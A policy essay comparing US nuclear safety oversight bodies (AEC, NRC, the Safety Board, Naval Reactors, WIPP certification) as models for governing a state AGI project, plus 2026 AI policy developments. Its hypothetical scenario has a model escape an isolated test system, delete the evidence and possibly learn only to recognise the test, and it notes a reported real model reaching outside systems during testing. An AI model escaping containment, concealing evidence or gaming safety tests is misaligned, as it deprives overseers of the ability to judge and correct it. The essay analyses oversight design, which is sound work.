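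Kaptur and Murray asked DOE's acting inspector general, Sarah Nelson, to investigate Project Velocity. They wanted to know whether contractors had drafted any of the new language, what safety analysis DOE had done and whether the main purpose had been to cut costs. They also asked whether the changes would make it harder for federal officials to notice accidents and workers' exposure to hazards early. They requested a briefing within 30 days on the review's scope and timing. By then, DOE had been able to use the revised directives for three months.

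## Naval Reactors and safety authority inside the program

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and DOE office, regulates itself, and neither the NRC nor the Safety Board oversees it. DOE also regulates itself at the weapons plants, but Naval Reactors gives its safety authority far more power. The director has to deliver working reactors to the fleet and can also reject a design, keep an officer from commanding a nuclear ship or order a reactor to shut down.

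### Rickover's two jobs

Soon after the Second World War, Captain Hyman Rickover of the Navy's ship design bureau went to Oak Ridge with several colleagues to learn about reactors. The Navy created a nuclear power branch in August 1948 and put him in charge. By 1949 he had arranged an agreement that let him run the work for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). He headed matching offices in both. The joint organization is formally called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program.

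The AEC controlled reactors and nuclear fuel, but the Navy had to build and sail the ships. Rickover held posts in both, so he could ask for something as a naval officer and approve it as an AEC official.

Rickover hired Westinghouse to develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water and General Electric to study one cooled by liquid metal. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea with the water-cooled design in 1955, and USS Seawolf followed with the liquid-metal design in 1957. Seawolf ran successfully until its first refueling, but the Navy decided that water was better suited to ships and has used it in every later class.

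Rickover did not always choose the most cautious option. The land-based prototype of the Nautilus reactor had so many automatic safety devices that it kept shutting itself down, so he disabled some of them. He may well have been right, since a submarine that loses power under water is also in danger. But he was responsible for both the reactor's safety and getting the submarine to sea, and he did not need an outside regulator's consent.

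### The 1982 order

Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. According to *Naval Nuclear Power*, a page on a website about one submarine, he retired at 82 under pressure from Navy Secretary John Lehman. Much of his power was personal, so a successor could easily have lost it. On February 1, 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement.

The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one director in charge of both the Navy and DOE parts of the program. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. An officer who gets the job is nominated for four-star admiral, and so does not have to defer to the admirals who command the fleets. The term is eight years, longer than most cabinet secretaries serve.

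The director of Naval Reactors has direct access to the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy, and is responsible for the reactors from research and design to disposal. The job includes setting and enforcing safety standards for crews, workers and the public. The director also has a say in choosing and assigning the people who operate the reactors.

Congress wrote the order into law in 1984 and again in 1999. The 1999 law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, also made the director a deputy administrator of NNSA and kept most of the order in force "until changed by law". Ending the order would therefore take an act of Congress, whereas a president can normally cancel a predecessor's executive order alone.

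The director's job is less secure than the eight-year term suggests. The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can end the term early if they both agree, and the order does not require them to give a reason. Neither can do it alone, but a president who wanted the director gone could tell both to agree and replace either one who refused. Directors can also leave early for other reasons, as did Admiral John Richardson, who served only from 2012 to 2015.

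*Trump v. Slaughter* changed little at Naval Reactors because the director never had for-cause removal protection. The order does not require the secretaries to explain publicly why they overruled or removed a director. By contrast, the Secretary of Energy must publish his reasons for rejecting a Safety Board recommendation.

### How the director stops work

In 2003, two senior Naval Reactors officials, Thomas Beckett and Storm Kauffman, explained the system at a Safety Board hearing. Headquarters then had about 380 people, roughly half of them engineers, and was responsible for 103 reactors. According to slides the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program prepared for the hearing, headquarters approved "almost every design detail and procedure".

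One of the program's contractors usually proposed a new technical requirement. Every headquarters group with an interest reviewed the proposal, and the contractor had to resolve their comments before headquarters issued the requirement. Anyone who later wanted to depart from it generally needed written approval. Beckett said the answer to a waiver request was usually no. If a requirement turned out to be too narrow, headquarters preferred to rewrite it for everyone.

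The director's influence over people matters as much as the control of designs. Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the program, and his successors were still doing this in 2003. New officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning to operate a real reactor. They must later pass an examination set by headquarters to qualify as engineering officers, and complete a course there before they can command a nuclear-powered ship. If Naval Reactors has doubts about an officer, it can keep them from getting a ship even when the rest of the Navy thinks highly of them.

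Headquarters also has its own staff at the laboratories and shipyards. According to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), each shipyard has a DOE representative who reports to the director, with at least one assistant who checks full time how the yard and its ships control radiation. The technicians who monitor radioactive work must also stop anyone whose actions could cause a radiological problem.

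Kauffman told the Safety Board that site representatives could stop a job they considered unsafe. If a representative ordered a training reactor shut down, it could not restart until someone had explained the problem to the director and he had agreed the solution was adequate. Representatives rarely had to use this power, because the site would usually stop the work itself first.

An examining board inspects ships at sea and watches their crews respond to simulated emergencies. A crew that fails badly enough can lose permission to run its reactor until it trains further and passes another examination.

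Kauffman gave an example of how quickly headquarters could act. Earlier in 2003, after someone raised a concern about an electrical circuit, engineers studied it for about 36 hours, then restricted how crews could operate their plants while others worked overtime on a permanent repair. He did not identify the equipment, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger was. But Naval Reactors did not have to prove its case to another agency or negotiate with a company, as the NRC did with the owner of Davis-Besse. It could also assign its own engineers to the repair, whereas a regulator that orders a shutdown has to wait for the operator to fix the problem.

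The program's laboratory contracts also reduced the pressure to hurry. The companies running the laboratories earned a fee based on an agreed amount of work, with no bonus for meeting a deadline. Shipbuilding contracts did include cost and schedule incentives.

### A very good record

The program reports these results:

| Measure | Figure | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Distance traveled on nuclear power | More than 179 million miles | To April 2026 |
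| Reactor operation | Over 7,600 reactor-years | To December 2024 |
| Reactors in operation | 97 | December 2024 |
| Total radiation dose to everyone monitored | 340 rem, about 2 percent of the 1966 peak | 2025 |
| Highest dose to any one person | No more than 2 rem a year | 1980 to 2025 |
| Reactor accidents | None | Whole history |

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and a rem is a unit of radiation dose. The mileage figure comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) and presumably originated with the program. The claim about accidents is in the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*.

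Naval Reactors has an especially strong record on radiation exposure. It adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, and the same limit did not become binding on the NRC's licensees until 1994. In 2025, the average dose to nuclear-trained sailors living on the ships was less than 3 percent of what an average American receives from natural sources. The program still requires its facilities to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty the NRC has proposed to drop.

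A companion report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), estimates that the program has released a total of less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity near the coast in each year since 1971. This is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbor water that a single submarine displaces.

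The program does not count the Navy's two nuclear submarine losses, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, as reactor accidents. That is reasonable in a record of reactor safety, but the ship's safety matters just as much to the crew, and the two can conflict. Kauffman told the Board that his office had to balance the safety of the reactor, the ship, its personnel and the public because no single set of requirements could maximize all four.

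### Who keeps the record

Nearly all of these figures come from Naval Reactors. Its staff wrote the two 2026 reports, and its director, Admiral William Houston, approved them. The program could therefore decide what to count, though this does not make the figures wrong.

The program's table of radiation injury claims lists 1,902 claims over its whole history, of which 73 succeeded. But since 2023 the table has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 claims connected with the program, and the department granted 128.

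The program discloses in a footnote that it left these claims out of the table, and argues that the awards had no medical or scientific justification. It may be right, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses involved were below 1 rem and claims had risen sharply after a 2022 law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances. But the program could have included the claims and made the same argument beside the table. Readers who look only at the total will miss successful claims from one year that outnumber all those the table shows for seven decades.

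Minor accidents are harder to track because the program, as it improved, widened its definition of a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This is a good way to keep people alert, but as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, it makes incident counts useless for comparing decades. They rely instead on a DOE threshold that has stayed nearly constant, a dose of at least 10 rem to one person, and report that no incident in the program has ever reached it. That is good evidence about serious overexposure, but it does not show how often a reactor has come close to an accident.

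The public has also had less general information about the program in recent years. The program's general report did not appear from 2021 to 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025). The annual environmental reports continued during those years.

### Outside checks without a veto

Outside agencies have examined parts of the program. In 1983, federal occupational health researchers found that Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine measured its workers' radiation doses accurately and that unreported accidents were very unlikely. GAO concluded in 1991, after a 14-month review, that exposures at the program's DOE facilities were generally lower than at commercial plants and other DOE sites, and in 2001 it praised the program's "strong internal controls".

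Outside scientists have also studied death rates among submariners and shipyard workers. All but one study found no discernible link between cancer deaths and radiation from naval reactors. The exception found that leukemia risk rose slightly with dose in a limited group.

EPA and state officials regularly inspect the program's laboratories and prototype sites under environmental laws, and some states do their own radiation monitoring near the ships. Their results have been consistent with the Navy's. EPA used to survey the harbors too, but its latest reports date from 2005, according to Mueller and colleagues.

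The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have reviewed new naval designs, including the Virginia-class submarine in 2002. These reviews give the Navy an expert second opinion, but they are only advisory.

GAO still audits the program. It found that Naval Reactors could save billions of dollars and 15 years by working with DOE's cleanup office to dispose of retired facilities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). Naval Reactors is evidently open to auditors, but none of these outside bodies could order it to shut down a reactor.

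### Does the structure explain the record?

When accidents are rare, a record without any is limited evidence of safety. If each naval reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the program would still have had about a 22 percent chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without one. Its record makes a risk much above 1 in 2,500 a year unlikely, but it can't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 20,000. The low radiation doses are stronger evidence of careful work, because they are measured in thousands of people every year.

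Even if the program is as safe as it appears, the director's authority may not be the main reason. Naval reactors are similar to one another in design, and engineers have spent 70 years learning how they behave. The reactors are also small and fairly simple, and if one floods with seawater, the water helps cool the fuel. The weapons complex includes plutonium workshops, waste tanks and explosives, many in one-of-a-kind buildings. A headquarters of a few hundred people probably could not know all of these as well as Naval Reactors knows its plants.

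Naval Reactors' two main laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people, or about 80 for each operating reactor. The Department of Energy (2025) requests the program's budget in a separate appropriation, so other NNSA managers cannot easily spend it on warheads. The program also chooses its staff carefully. In 2003, it recruited mostly straight from college so it could teach people its practices before they learned different ones elsewhere.

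I would give more weight to the customer's interests.

The Navy needs its ships to come back, and their crews live close to the reactors. Nuclear-powered ships also visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and a serious accident could close many of those ports to them. Safety therefore usually serves the Navy's mission. At the weapons plants, managers could meet their production goals even when the plants harmed people living nearby, often years later.

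Secrecy could also make the program look safer than it is. The Navy could hardly hide an accident that spread radioactivity through a harbor, but it could keep a near miss at sea secret. A commercial plant has to report such events to the NRC, which publishes many of the reports.

Despite these explanations, the director's authority may also have mattered. The AEC and later DOE also regulated their own production reactors, and did it badly at Savannah River, so self-regulation alone does not explain the Navy's results. It probably helped that naval engineers could refuse a waiver or keep a reactor shut down, and that the director understood their reasons. But the authority, funding, simple designs and careful selection of staff have existed together for most of the program's history, so we cannot tell from the record how well the authority would work without the rest.

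### NASA and DOE try to copy it

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident cited Naval Reactors as an example of how to manage a dangerous technology. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control engineering requirements and all waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

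The Columbia board wanted to protect NASA's engineers from managers who were trying to keep the shuttle on schedule. By contrast, the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for delivering the reactors as well as for their safety. Rickover had dealt with the same conflict by putting an engineer in charge of both.

NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, but later ran it largely through the directors of its field centers. This kept technical decisions closer to the people doing the work. It also made the engineers more dependent on local managers, and the engineers never had anything like the Navy director's control over budgets, training and careers.

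NASA had also studied the Navy's methods directly, in an exchange that produced a two-volume report. Kauffman recalled that the visitors were surprised that even the public affairs officer at Naval Reactors had technical training. An agency can copy an organization chart in a few months, but filling every management job with people who can follow an engineering argument takes much longer.

The Safety Board invited Beckett and Kauffman in 2003 because it was worried about DOE's oversight of its contractors. The Board was a friendly audience. Its vice chairman, John Eggenberger, had worked for the naval program as a contractor for 12 years, and some other members and staff had come from the program. The chairman, John Conway, called the director's long term in office essential. Beckett was more cautious, warning that the program's lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions,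 cultures, leaders or experience.

In 2004, the Board recommended that DOE set up a central technical authority for nuclear safety. DOE accepted, but gave the role to senior officials who already ran its programs, supported by small staffs of nuclear safety experts. These officials had many other duties and no eight-year term. DOE had come closer to the naval model under Watkins, the former submariner, but his methods depended heavily on his being in charge.

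Naval Reactors has been part of NNSA since 2000, so NNSA had an example to follow within its own organization. Yet NNSA's leaders overruled their own experts on the fire safety exemption for the underground laboratory. The director of Naval Reactors could also overrule his experts, but he would have the training to argue with them about the engineering, and he would probably still be responsible for the reactor several years later.

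## The designs applied to a state AGI project

Suppose the government runs a classified AGI project and its latest model has failed a safety test. Engineers told the model to work inside an isolated computer system, and it found a way out and deleted the evidence. They retrained it and it now passes, but some of them suspect it has only learned to recognize the test. The project's managers want to start a new three-month training run on Monday with four times as much computing power, and intelligence officials say a rival country is close.

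The engineers' worry in this hypothetical example is realistic. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them and that hasty fixes for bad behavior can teach a model to deceive.

### One decision, five designs

The table applies the powers and timings of the nuclear cases to Monday's decision. It assumes that Congress copied each design closely, including its weaknesses. Congress could override any of these bodies by passing a law.

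| Design | Who must agree | What the safety authority sees | Time taken or allowed in nuclear cases | Who can override it | Who learns of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission that builds and regulates (AEC) | A majority of the commissioners, who also run the project | Everything | About two months from the advisers' letter to the Fermi permit | The president, by replacing commissioners | The project, and any committee in Congress that knows to ask |
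| Licensing commission (NRC) | The commission | Whatever it requires before granting a license | Three years for Yucca Mountain; five days for the 1979 shutdown orders | The president, by replacing commissioners or designating the project as military | Cleared officials and committees |
| Advisory board (Safety Board) | Nobody outside the project | What the project hands over, despite a broad legal right to more | 75 to 120 days for an answer; 165 to 255 days for a plan | The secretary in charge, with written reasons | Committees in both houses |
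| Internal director (Naval Reactors) | The director | Everything | 36 hours for the electrical problem in 2003 | The secretaries above the director, and the president | Whoever the director tells |
| Certification required by statute (WIPP) | The head of another agency | What the law makes the project submit | About 19 months | The president, by replacing that official | Cleared officials and committees |

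Under the AEC's design, the commissioners voting on the run may already have promised the president a date for the new model. They would probably approve the run with a condition, such as requiring the engineers to settle the question about the test before anyone uses the model. The AEC handled the Fermi reactor this way. Approving construction first made some sense for a reactor, because a plant without fuel cannot melt down. But a model may become dangerous partway through training, so a condition on its use could come too late.

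Under a licensing commission, the run would not start on Monday, because the managers would first have to show that the retrained model is safe enough to build on. The engineers' doubts might be enough for the commission to refuse. A commission applying a standard like the NRC's would have to ignore the rival's progress, since it is not evidence about safety. Officials who believed they were about to lose their lead would find this hard to accept and would take their case to the president.

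A classified licensing hearing would also lack neighbors and environmental groups to argue against the application. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a partial substitute, based on the NRC's process for staff who disagree with a technical decision. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the objection. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them. This would help an engineer who distrusts one test, but it would not replace an outside opponent with the time and motive to read the whole application.

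If the safety body can only advise, it cannot stop training from starting on Monday. Like the Safety Board, it could declare an imminent threat and write to the president the same day, but the Safety Board's statute sets no deadline for the president's decision.

An internal director could decide by Wednesday. She would understand the engineers' argument and could order a different kind of test, or move people from other work to design one. She might not refuse the run, though. Safety usually serves the Navy's mission, but an AGI director who is also responsible for staying ahead of the rival would have to choose between that and safety. If she approved the run, perhaps nobody outside the project would ever hear about the failed test.

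Certification works much like licensing, except that Congress writes the law for one named project, so the managers cannot argue that a general licensing law does not apply to them. The law could also order the project to delete a model that did not get its certificate, just as the original WIPP law made removal the default for experimental waste. It would be much harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model than it would have been for EPA to check that the waste barrels were gone.

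### Deadlines and doubling times

On the Safety Board's timetable, the secretary in charge could take 75 days to answer a draft recommendation sent on Monday, and by then the three-month run would be nearly over. If the secretary accepted it, the plan for carrying it out could arrive on day 165, about two and a half months after the run had ended.

AI models would also have improved in the meantime. METR, a research group that tests them, measures the tasks they can complete by how long each would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

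At four months per doubling, task length would grow about 2.6 times in 165 days, and more than four times if the secretary used both 45-day extensions. The statute then allows another year to finish the work, by which time task length would have grown about 20 times even without the extensions. By then, the project might be several models past the one the board wrote about.

This comparison is rough. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend could also slow.

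Licensing has a different problem with speed, because the project must wait while its rivals continue. EPA took about 19 months to certify WIPP, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow roughly 27 times. Officials could reasonably object to such a delay, whatever their views on safety. But regulators can also act quickly. The NRC shut five reactors within days in 1979, partly because its engineers already knew how to calculate the load on a pipe and how much it could safely bear.

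### What reactor regulators had

Reactor regulators could use established physics, numerical limits on radiation doses, and records from operating plants. They still made serious mistakes, including the risk estimate for Davis-Besse that left out corrosion. But other engineers could find these mistakes because they mostly agreed on what a correct analysis would look like.

AGI safety has no agreed equivalent of "adequate protection". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the NRC expects reactor designs to keep the chance of a large core meltdown below 1 in 10,000 per year. For AI, the government's risk management framework lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate, so she would have the project's safety board set the limits. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen, so two careful boards could read the same file on the retrained model and reach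 opposite decisions. A court would struggle to find either decision unreasonable.

Unlike a reactor, which stays where it is, a trained model can be run elsewhere by anyone who obtains a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Stopping a training run would leave the failed model in existence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign governments without their own government's help. A state project might guard them better, but its safety body would have to treat theft of the model as part of the danger, whereas the NRC does not have to consider the theft of a power reactor.

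Most of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies that build them. A shortage of reactor experts was one reason not to split the AEC in 1954. An AGI project might make today's shortage of AI experts worse by drafting many or most of the companies' staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit board members from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She warns against relying on general credentials. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

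### A review of nuclear analogies

The academic literature often discusses these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, and kept only works that examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations about AI. She sorted them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

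The authors she reviewed often note that AI is software and advances unusually fast, that outsiders struggle to monitor it, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger. They also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. This last difference would largely disappear in a state AGI project.

Hatz's central finding is that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even where the two differ. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. Studying it can also reveal when a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not hold for AI, before anyone copies that policy.

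Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, officials could truthfully say before almost every training run that a rival was close. A law that let them override the safety body on that ground would give them a permanent exemption.

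The works on domestic regulation are mostly recent, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. They recommend that developers be required to prove that risks stay below set limits, and several recommend a single outside body to oversee developers. They also recommend monitoring a system through development, testing and deployment, and some draw on nuclear law for ways to assign liability or report accidents. But they are mainly about agencies that regulate companies. Hatz's summary of them discusses the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration but not the Safety Board or Naval Reactors. Their optimism may be justified for private AI developers but wrong for a government-run project.

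### Safety cases, thresholds and chips

Supporters of strict AI oversight would address the missing standard by requiring the developer to argue that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with serious hazards have used safety cases for years. In the example, the run would not start unless the managers could explain why the retrained model's good result shows that it is safe, and not merely that it recognized the test.

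This puts the burden of proof on the project, as reactor licensing puts it on the applicant, and does not require the regulator to have a formula. But nobody may be able to meet that burden. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's are not yet possible, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause at some point. A president who had just funded a race to AGI could easily see her rule as a ban.

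Staged thresholds are meant to deal with speed. The safety body and the project agree in advance which results would stop the work and when to test for them, so they can have most of the argument before anyone is waiting to start. The company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, OpenAI's policy was to run new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If the algorithms stayed the same, Monday's run would require two rounds of tests under OpenAI's interval, one under Anthropic's and none under DeepMind's. No interval helps much if the model behaves well only during tests. Nuclear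 inspectors don't have this problem with reactors, though the operators might behave better when an inspector is in the room.

Regulators could also control the chips. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that AI hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical and comes from a few suppliers. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that hardware controls are much less useful once someone releases a trained model.

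Finding the chips would be easy in a state project, because the government would own or rent the data center. Inspectors could work there, as the Safety Board's do at the weapons plants, and the law could forbid any run above a certain size without their consent. This rule would be fairly close to a reactor license, but it would do little about the model that failed the test, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

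### A board that could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these ideas in her plan for a centralized project. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new compute threshold. The board would also approve or refuse the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. It would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors on the site have.

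A supermajority of the board would have to accept the managers' safety case before the training run began, after the first and longest stage of training, and before anyone used the model internally. The managers would need another such vote each time they wanted to give the model access to more systems or data. This would give the board a veto, and the work would have to wait if the board did nothing.

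Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once by contacting one designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but considers the risk worth taking because a dangerous model might leave very little time to react.

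The president could also order an immediate halt to a training run on his own. In her plan, though, the board decides whether training resumes, so he could not restart the run alone. The NRC and the Safety Board have no comparable arrangement with the president.

Hastings-Woodhouse, writing nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, suggests appointing the board much as presidents appoint NRC commissioners. A president could now probably dismiss such members for voting no. She also acknowledges that fear of a rival might affect how much risk the board accepts, even though its job would be limited to technical safety. In the example, the intelligence officials might sway the board without giving it an order, just by presenting a frightening briefing the week before the vote.

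### What the White House has set up

The bodies and agreements that President Trump announced in autumn 2026 do not include a veto. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent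 external auditor or evaluator to check them again. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

An outside auditor is better than a company judging itself. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company will presumably choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the auditor reports that a control has failed, the company can keep training while it repairs the control.

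The accord also doesn't bind anyone in the government. If the six companies' engineers went to work for a classified project, the companies' auditors might lack the clearances to audit their work there. The signatories did say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump gave it the task of keeping America in the lead and said that it reports to him and his chief of staff, according to his announcement as quoted in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

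The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter calls for better responses to incidents under the powers agencies already have.

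Like the AEC, the Force has to promote a technology and watch over its dangers, but it cannot refuse anything, whereas the AEC could refuse a license. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he would probably advise going ahead with Monday's run. The most useful part for safety is the incident reporting system, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the four leaders, is building for the companies. If the Pentagon ran the AGI project and used the same system, news of the failed test would go to a senior official of the department that wanted the new model.

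The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and lawsuits, advising on legislation, and acting as the department's contact with the Force. Prosecutors can punish a crime after it happens, but nobody needs the task force's permission to train a model.

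### A company that stopped itself

The closest real parallel to the failed test happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause.

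Through self-regulation, OpenAI therefore stopped a large training run quickly. None of the public bodies described here could have ordered it to stop. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to continue. It may have judged correctly, but outsiders had little way to check.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promised continued support for state laws until Congress acts. A mandatory rule need not give the regulator a veto. A law that required a regulator to accept a safety case before training continued past some threshold would be licensing. If the developer only had to write and file the safety case, the run could go ahead while officials were still reading it.

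### Bills in Congress

Congress had several stronger proposals before it in late November 2026. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system in an emergency. A company that defied the order could owe $20 million a day. The bill was introduced in July (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It was still in committee in late November, although its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the end of the session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

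This would be a real power to halt work, but it would not apply to the state project. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to others, and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. The classified model is not for sale. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a failed safety test would not count. Even for a company, an order would come after an incident, and the law would not require anyone's consent before training.

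Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only the department could then act to block a model's release or use, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

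A clear advantage of giving the decision to a judge is that the president cannot dismiss judges. But the judge could act only if the Secretary of Commerce asked, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. A Secretary seems unlikely to go to court to stop the president's own AGI project. The thresholds for damage and deaths would also make it difficult to act on a suspicion like the engineers'. And because the power covers release and use, it might not cover a training run.

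The president cannot dismiss state regulators, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would limit what states can require. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary under which states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but the sponsors had not yet released new bill text.

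The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both houses in September, would go furthest. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the training of any system that uses at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. As with a licensing commission, leaving jobs unfilled would prolong the pause. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which only required companies to report on their models. The bill would also ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

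A ban on training would stop Monday's run if the ban applied to the government as well as to companies. Congress would need to state this clearly to avoid repeating DOE's exemption from reactor licensing.

Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, and some Democrats want to begin with a pause on advanced AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for safety rules and sees some Republican interest, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under a divided government. Trump, who opposes strict AI regulation, could veto a bill that gave someone else the power to stop his AGI project.
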